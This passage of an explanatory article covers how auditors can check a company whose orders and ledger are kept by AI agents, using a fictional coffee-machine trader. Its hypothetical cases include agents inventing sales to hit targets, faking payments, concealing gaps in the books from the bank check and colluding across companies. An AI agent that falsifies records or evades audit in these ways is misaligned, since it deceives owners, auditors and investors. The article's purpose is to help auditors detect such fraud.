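An investigator can also put an agent back in the same situation and run it again, provided the company has kept the same model, instructions and files. A few clean runs prove little, though. If an agent falsifies an entry in one run out of ten, the chance that twenty runs will all be clean is

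0.9^20 ≈ 12%

Human review seems to greatly reduce ordinary mistakes. Public Accountant cites a Stanford–MIT study in which accountants who used AI tools finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, with no loss of quality. The accountants still did the accounting themselves, rather than leaving an agent alone with the ledger for a year.

### What auditors have noticed

Rakesh Shaunak, chief executive of the British accounting firm MHA, has not so far seen a widespread rise in clients deliberately supplying false data, according to City AM's *AI-enhanced deception*. But he has seen finance teams use AI to draft explanations, summaries and papers on how to account for particular items. James Polson, an audit partner at Deloitte, thinks AI has increased the risk of falsified evidence.

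The same article cites a figure from the expense software company SAP Concur that Google searches for "AI receipts" rose by 340% between September and November 2025. Searches don't show how many receipts were forged, and some of the people searching were probably worried employers. *AI, Deepfakes, & Digital Assets* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, an American body that represents audit firms, states that fraudsters are using generative AI to falsify documents and accounting records, but it does not estimate how often. These accounts also cover only what auditors have noticed.

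The drafted explanations may matter more than the forged receipts. They are legal and often useful, and an auditor may accept a clear paper from a client more readily than a clumsy one. But a paper from the client is internal evidence whether a person or an AI model wrote it. EY once accepted Jan Marsalek's memos in place of replies from Wirecard's customers, and a finance team with an AI model could now supply a fluent memo for every missing reply. Esther Mallowah, who heads technology policy at the accountants' institute ICAEW, told City AM that auditors may need to be present when a client generates key evidence.

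## Checking a business whose AI agents write its records

When AI agents write a company's orders, invoices and ledger, all these records are internal evidence, no matter how many there are. The checks that could have exposed Madoff and Wirecard sooner still work there, but the auditor has to find out which records the agents can change.

### An invented trading company

Alder Trading is a fictional company that buys coffee machines for €1,500 each and sells them to cafés for €2,000, which the cafés pay on delivery. One AI agent buys the machines, another sells them, a third pays the bills and a fourth keeps the ledger. The owner and a finance manager are the only people in the office. A storage firm keeps the machines, and a carrier delivers them.

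The year's ledger shows 12,000 sales worth €24 million. Suppose that 360 of them, or 3%, never happened. The owner had set monthly targets, and the selling agent met them by inventing orders. The ledger agent then recorded payments to match, so the accounts contain €720,000 that nobody paid. Each false sale has an order, a delivery note and an invoice.

The auditor starts by listing every system the agents can log in to, and tests their permissions herself instead of relying on the finance manager's description. Alder's software also keeps a log in which each agent signs its entries with a cryptographic key. A signed log proves who wrote an entry and when, not that the entry is true. For each check she therefore needs a source that the agents cannot write to:

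| Check | Source | How the auditor reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible results | The storage firm's loading bay | She visits it and asks how many machines it can send out in a day |
| Outside records | Scans by the carrier's drivers | She writes to the carrier's head office, using an address from a public register |
| Bank confirmation | The bank's own books | She writes to the bank, which replies directly to her |
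| Terms of unusual contracts | The customer's own copy | She asks a director of the customer's company |
| Cash | The bank's list of payments in and out | The bank gives her read-only access |

The carrier and the bank will probably want Alder's permission first. The owner can give it with a signature, and a refusal would be a warning sign.

The loading bay can send out 60 machines a day, and the storage firm works 250 days a year:

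60 × 250 = 15,000

Alder could therefore have made 12,000 sales, so the first check finds no problem. It would have caught a ledger with 18,000 sales, but if only 3% of the sales are false, the total is still possible.

The drivers scan each machine when they hand it over, and their scans add up to 11,640, which is 360 fewer than the sales in the ledger. The auditor can see this gap without knowing which sales are false, just as FTI needed only totals to show that Madoff's firm did not hold the shares on its statements. She still has to rule out honest explanations, such as cafés that collected their own machines. She also has to ask for the drivers' scans, not the carrier's list of bookings. Alder's selling agent creates the entries in that list when it books deliveries on the carrier's website, so the list could contain all 12,000 sales.

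According to the ledger, Alder had €2.4 million in the bank at the end of the year, but the bank confirmation shows €1.68 million. The difference equals the €720,000 of false sales, because the ledger agent recorded all of them as paid.

Alder's ledger also contains one sale unlike the other 12,000. On 29 December a dealer sent its own lorries to collect 500 machines for €900,000, payable in ninety days. The two companies' agents agreed by message that the dealer could return any machines it had not sold by the end of March, without paying for them. Alder has therefore lent the dealer stock and should not yet have recorded a sale. If the auditor asks the dealer whether it owes €900,000, it may well say yes, because the invoice shows that amount. She has to ask what terms the dealer agreed to, including any right to return the machines. The storage firm's records for April will show whether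 the machines came back.

Some of Enron's sales may have depended on promises that nobody wrote down. AI agents are likely to leave more evidence of such promises, since they usually negotiate in writing. But the promise may be in a long message exchange that no person at either company has read, while the contract file contains only the invoice.

The last check, on cash, matters because the ledger agent could make the ledger agree with the bank balance by recording €720,000 spent on software that Alder never bought. Accountants can treat software as an asset, so the profit would hardly change.

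| € million | Bank | Ledger with false sales | Ledger with false sales and false software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Received | 23.28 | 24.00 | 24.00 |
| Paid out | 22.80 | 22.80 | 23.52 |
| End of year | 1.68 | 2.40 | 1.68 |

The balance in the last column is right, and the bank would confirm it. Only the bank's list of the year's payments shows that €720,000 never came in and another €720,000 never went out.

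Somebody could defeat this check too by moving real money in a circle. If Alder paid €720,000 to an accomplice, who sent it back under the names of cafés, every payment would appear in the bank's list. The auditor would have to find out who had really sent the money. But the drivers' scans would still be 360 short, which is a good reason to do more than one check.

### How many customers to ask

If the carrier has no useful records, the auditor can write to the cafés and ask whether they bought a machine. Writing to all of them would take a long time, so she picks some sales at random.

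When a share p of the sales is false, one sale picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − p. If she picks n sales, they are all genuine with probability (1 − p)^n. Her chance of finding at least one false sale is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 3% of the sales false and 100 truthful answers, this comes to:

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

| Share of sales that are false | 50 answers | 100 answers | 300 answers |
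|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 3% | 78% | 95% | More than 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false sale, she needs about 3 ÷ p answers, where p is the share of sales that are false. That is 100 answers if 3% of sales are false and 3,000 if 0.1% are.

If at least 3% of the sales were false, 100 truthful answers would have had at most a 5% chance of revealing none of them. The chance that Alder's books are honest also depends on how likely fraud was before the check, so a clean result doesn't mean that chance is 95%.

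The calculation also assumes that Alder's agents have no hand in the answers. If half of the 100 go through channels that the agents control, such as a customer mailbox run by the selling agent, those 50 can all confirm the sales whether or not they took place. Only the other 50 can expose a false one:

1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 78%

If the agents control all the channels, her chance is zero, and sending more letters will not help.

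Even 78% may be too high, because it is based on the assumption that the agents control the channels for true and false sales equally often. An agent that invents a café also has to invent its email address, while a real café has its own. If the auditor takes the addresses from Alder's customer file, she might get 97 honest answers from real cafés and three false ones from invented cafés, and find nothing wrong. She should look up each café in a public register before she writes to it, because a café that isn't listed may be invented.

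Missing replies can mislead her in the same way. Suppose 60 cafés answer and 40 don't. An invented café with no working address never answers, so all the false sales in her sample may be among the 40. If she replaces those 40 with cafés that do answer, she may throw out the sales she was looking for. She needs other outside evidence for each café that doesn't answer, such as a driver's scan.

Random selection works badly for one large amount. In the ledger, Alder's €2.4 million is spread over seven bank accounts, with €2.1 million in the largest. If the auditor picked 100 items at random from the 12,000 sales and seven accounts, she would have less than a 1% chance of picking that one:

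100 ÷ 12,007 ≈ 0.8%

She should ask the bank about the cash balance first. One reply covers €2.1 million, as much as answers about 1,050 sales would. It may also expose many false sales at once, because their invented proceeds have to be recorded somewhere, often in the cash balance. At Wirecard, a few trust accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion, and no sample of card payments could have shown whether the money was there.

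The PCAOB standard on evidence lets auditors pick items to test because they are large or suspicious. But auditors may not project the results onto the items they did not pick, so they still need a random sample of the ordinary sales.

### Testing every entry

Auditors have relied on samples because nobody could read every record, and large audit firms now say AI is removing this limit. EY (2026) reports that its audit platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year, and in April 2026 the firm began building AI agents into it. Christopher Alkan, a business journalist, quotes Sebastian Stöckle, KPMG's head of audit innovation, on a shift to "analysis of entire data populations instead of sampling". Both firms say people will still make the judgements.

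Software that checks every record can catch errors that a random sample would probably miss. Suppose Alder's paying agent has paid 12 of 12,000 supplier invoices twice. A random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one of them, and that invoice would look normal on its own. The mistake shows up only when the invoice is compared with all the others, which software can do in seconds. Software can also find payments just below the limit that needs the owner's approval, or a rule that an agent has misapplied thousands of times. George Botic, then acting chair of the PCAOB, said in December 2025 that testing whole populations and automating manual work "can significantly reduce the risk of missing irregularities or unusual patterns". NYSSCPA's *PCAOB's Botic Flags Opportunities and Risks in AI* also reports his warning that auditors may come to trust the tools too much.

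An auditor can test every entry in a closed set of records without learning whether any of the transactions took place. Each of Alder's 360 false sales has a matching order, delivery note and invoice, so software that compares the sales with these documents will pass them all. KPMG had the same problem with Wirecard's payment data, which matched the partners' statements but had not come from an independent source.

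Svetlana Gadzhieva, an accountant writing for CalCPA, the California accountants' society, similarly says that neither an AI tool's list of exceptions nor a dashboard showing that everything has passed is enough evidence by itself.

Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different faults. Comparing all the records with one another is an excellent way to find duplicates, gaps and broken rules. It shows that the recorded items exist only if the second set of records comes from outside the business. If Alder's auditor got the carrier's scans directly and matched them with all 12,000 sales, she would learn more than from any sample, because she would also find out which 360 sales were false.

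A company's agents can still handle records that come from outside it. PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) describes a company that receives a daily feed of customer payments from its bank and converts it in its own accounting system. The auditor uses software to compare all the revenue with this feed. The PCAOB's staff consider this comparison insufficient unless the auditor also checks some of the receipts against bank statements or tests the company's controls over the feed. At Alder, the important control would be a rule that no agent can edit the feed. An agent that downloads the bank statements from the bank's website may also be able to change them before the auditor sees them.

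### An auditor and a bookkeeper built on the same model

Alder's ledger agent and the auditor's software may run on the same AI model without either company knowing. EY built its agents on Microsoft's Foundry, which other companies can also use. Foundry offers many models, so two companies that use it do not necessarily use the same one.

Suppose Alder's ledger agent has put 240 of 12,000 supplier invoices in the wrong account because it misreads a certain kind of contract. One auditing tool, built on a different model, overlooks a tenth of these errors. Another uses the same model as the ledger agent and misreads most of the same contracts:

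| | Different model | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 216 | 40 |
| Errors left in the accounts | 24 | 200 |
| Entries on which both tools agree | 98.2% | 99.7% |

These figures are invented, but they show how a high rate of agreement can mislead. The worse audit has the higher rate, so a manager who saw only the last row would prefer it.

An auditor can measure the problem by putting known errors into a copy of the ledger and counting how many her tool finds. She should use errors that the client's model really makes, because random typing mistakes would be too easy to find. Choosing a different model from the client's probably helps, but the two may still make some of the same mistakes because AI companies train their models on much of the same text. A person who reads a sample of the contracts can catch some of these shared mistakes. An outside record can also help, such as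 the number of machines the drivers scanned, which does not depend on how a model reads a contract.

### When the customer's agent answers

A café may have an AI agent too. When the auditor writes to ask whether the café bought a machine from Alder for €2,000, the agent searches the café's mailbox, finds Alder's invoice and answers yes. The answer is honest, and nobody at Alder has altered it. But it is based only on an invoice that Alder's agent wrote, so it gives the auditor no evidence independent of Alder's own records.

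The auditor can get a better answer by leaving the amount blank and asking for something Alder could not have supplied, such as the date the café's own bank paid. For a large sale, she can phone the café and ask a person whether the machine is there.

The problem would be worse if Alder had given its customers a free ordering agent. The cafés would find it convenient, but software run by Alder would then be answering the auditor on their behalf. She should therefore ask who operates the agent that answers her, as well as which company it answers for.

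Agents at separate companies might also work together, as some of the simulated vending machine agents did to fix prices. That price fixing is not evidence that agents would confirm each other's false invoices, and a café's agent has no obvious reason to do so. A dealer's agent might confirm one to keep Alder's generous return terms.

### More alerts than anyone can read

Software that tests every entry can flag far more entries than people have time to investigate. EY's agents work on a platform that it uses for some 160,000 audits a year, according to Alkan, so an average audit involves nearly nine million lines:

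1.4 trillion ÷ 160,000 = 8.75 million

If a test flagged one line in a thousand in a set of 8.75 million, the auditors would have 8,750 alerts to investigate. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about 36 weeks. The number of lines is much higher in large audits and much lower in small ones.

Under amended American rules, auditors must investigate the items that their software flags in detailed tests and decide whether these point to misstatements or weak controls. In its comments on the proposed rules, the Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents audit firms, asked for guidance on how to investigate such items when software tests the whole population. CalCPA reports that inspectors have more recently criticised firms that used AI to find unusual journal entries without recording how they had set it up or dealt with its false alarms.

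A team with too many alerts may raise the threshold until the list is short enough, which may hide the false entries, or have another AI agent clear the alerts, which brings back the problem of shared mistakes. The people who read the remaining alerts may also have less experience. According to Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch association of IT auditors, the first tasks AI is taking over are the reconciliations and document reviews that junior auditors used to learn from. They will have to judge the results of work they have never done.

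Alerts are more useful as a guide to which customers to ask. Suppose a test flags half of Alder's 360 false sales and 5% of its 11,640 genuine ones:

180 false + 582 genuine = 762 alerts

About 24% of the alerts are now false sales, compared with 3% of all sales. If the auditor picks 12 of them at random and gets truthful answers, her chance of finding a false sale is:

1 − 0.76^12 ≈ 96%

Twelve letters about flagged sales should uncover about as many false ones as a hundred letters about sales picked at random. This may be the best argument for using AI in an audit, because the software is used to select the sales to check and the evidence comes from an outsider. The method works only if the false sales look unusual. If Alder's agent copied the pattern of genuine sales so well that the test flagged 5% of the false sales, the same rate as for genuine ones, only 3% of the flagged sales would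 be false, the same share as in the whole ledger.

### What the rules require and leave open

In 2024 the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, amended its standards on audit evidence and on responding to risk. The changes were meant to make auditors who use software to analyse data less likely to sign their reports without enough evidence. They apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so companies that report by calendar year will first be audited under them for their 2026 accounts.

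The part that matters most for Alder concerns electronic information that a company received from outside and then gave to its auditor, such as a supplier's invoice. The Center for Audit Quality (2025) wrote to the PCAOB that audit firms still had questions about this part a few months before it took effect, and that some worried about whether they could comply. The PCAOB then relaxed its approach, and its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) allows auditors to skip separate testing if they conclude there is "no more than a remote possibility" that harmful changes have made the information unreliable.

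In the PCAOB staff's example, a company receives many small suppliers' invoices as PDF files and stores them unchanged. The auditor considers the risk low and accepts the files without further tests, which is sensible if the company's software only stores them. At Alder, the agent that files the invoices could also write one, so an auditor should test what the agent can do before calling that possibility remote. The example does not mention AI agents, so she would have to notice the difference herself.

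The American amendments cover software that analyses electronic information in general but, according to CalCPA, do not deal specifically with AI. CalCPA also says the PCAOB has not formally confirmed audit firms' view that existing standards allow them to use AI. The evidence standard does not mention auditors and clients using the same model. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that audit firms asked the PCAOB for guidance on AI in May 2026.

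Rules that leave so much to judgement need inspectors who will question that judgement, but the PCAOB's position has weakened. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. In 2025, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they checked at the four largest firms, down from 20% a year earlier. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, questions whether better auditing explains the whole improvement and suggests softer oversight as a possible cause, but describes this as speculation.

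In August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) published drafts of three revised international standards, including the one on audit evidence (IAASB, 2026). The drafts would strengthen the requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. The board chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, which will keep the standards from going out of date with each new AI model. The drafts are open for comment until 15 December 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target for the final versions.

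The board has also published the first of four guides to using AI tools in audits and plans to finish the series in 2027. According to the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*, the guides add no new requirements. They cover auditors' own tools, so they would not help Alder's auditor decide how to treat a ledger written by agents.

The revised standard on confirmations will take longer. The board discussed a first full draft in September 2026 and hopes to begin a public consultation in February 2027, according to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). It aims to have a final version in early 2028. Until then, an auditor who gets a reply from a café's AI agent will have to decide whether it counts as confirmation from the café.
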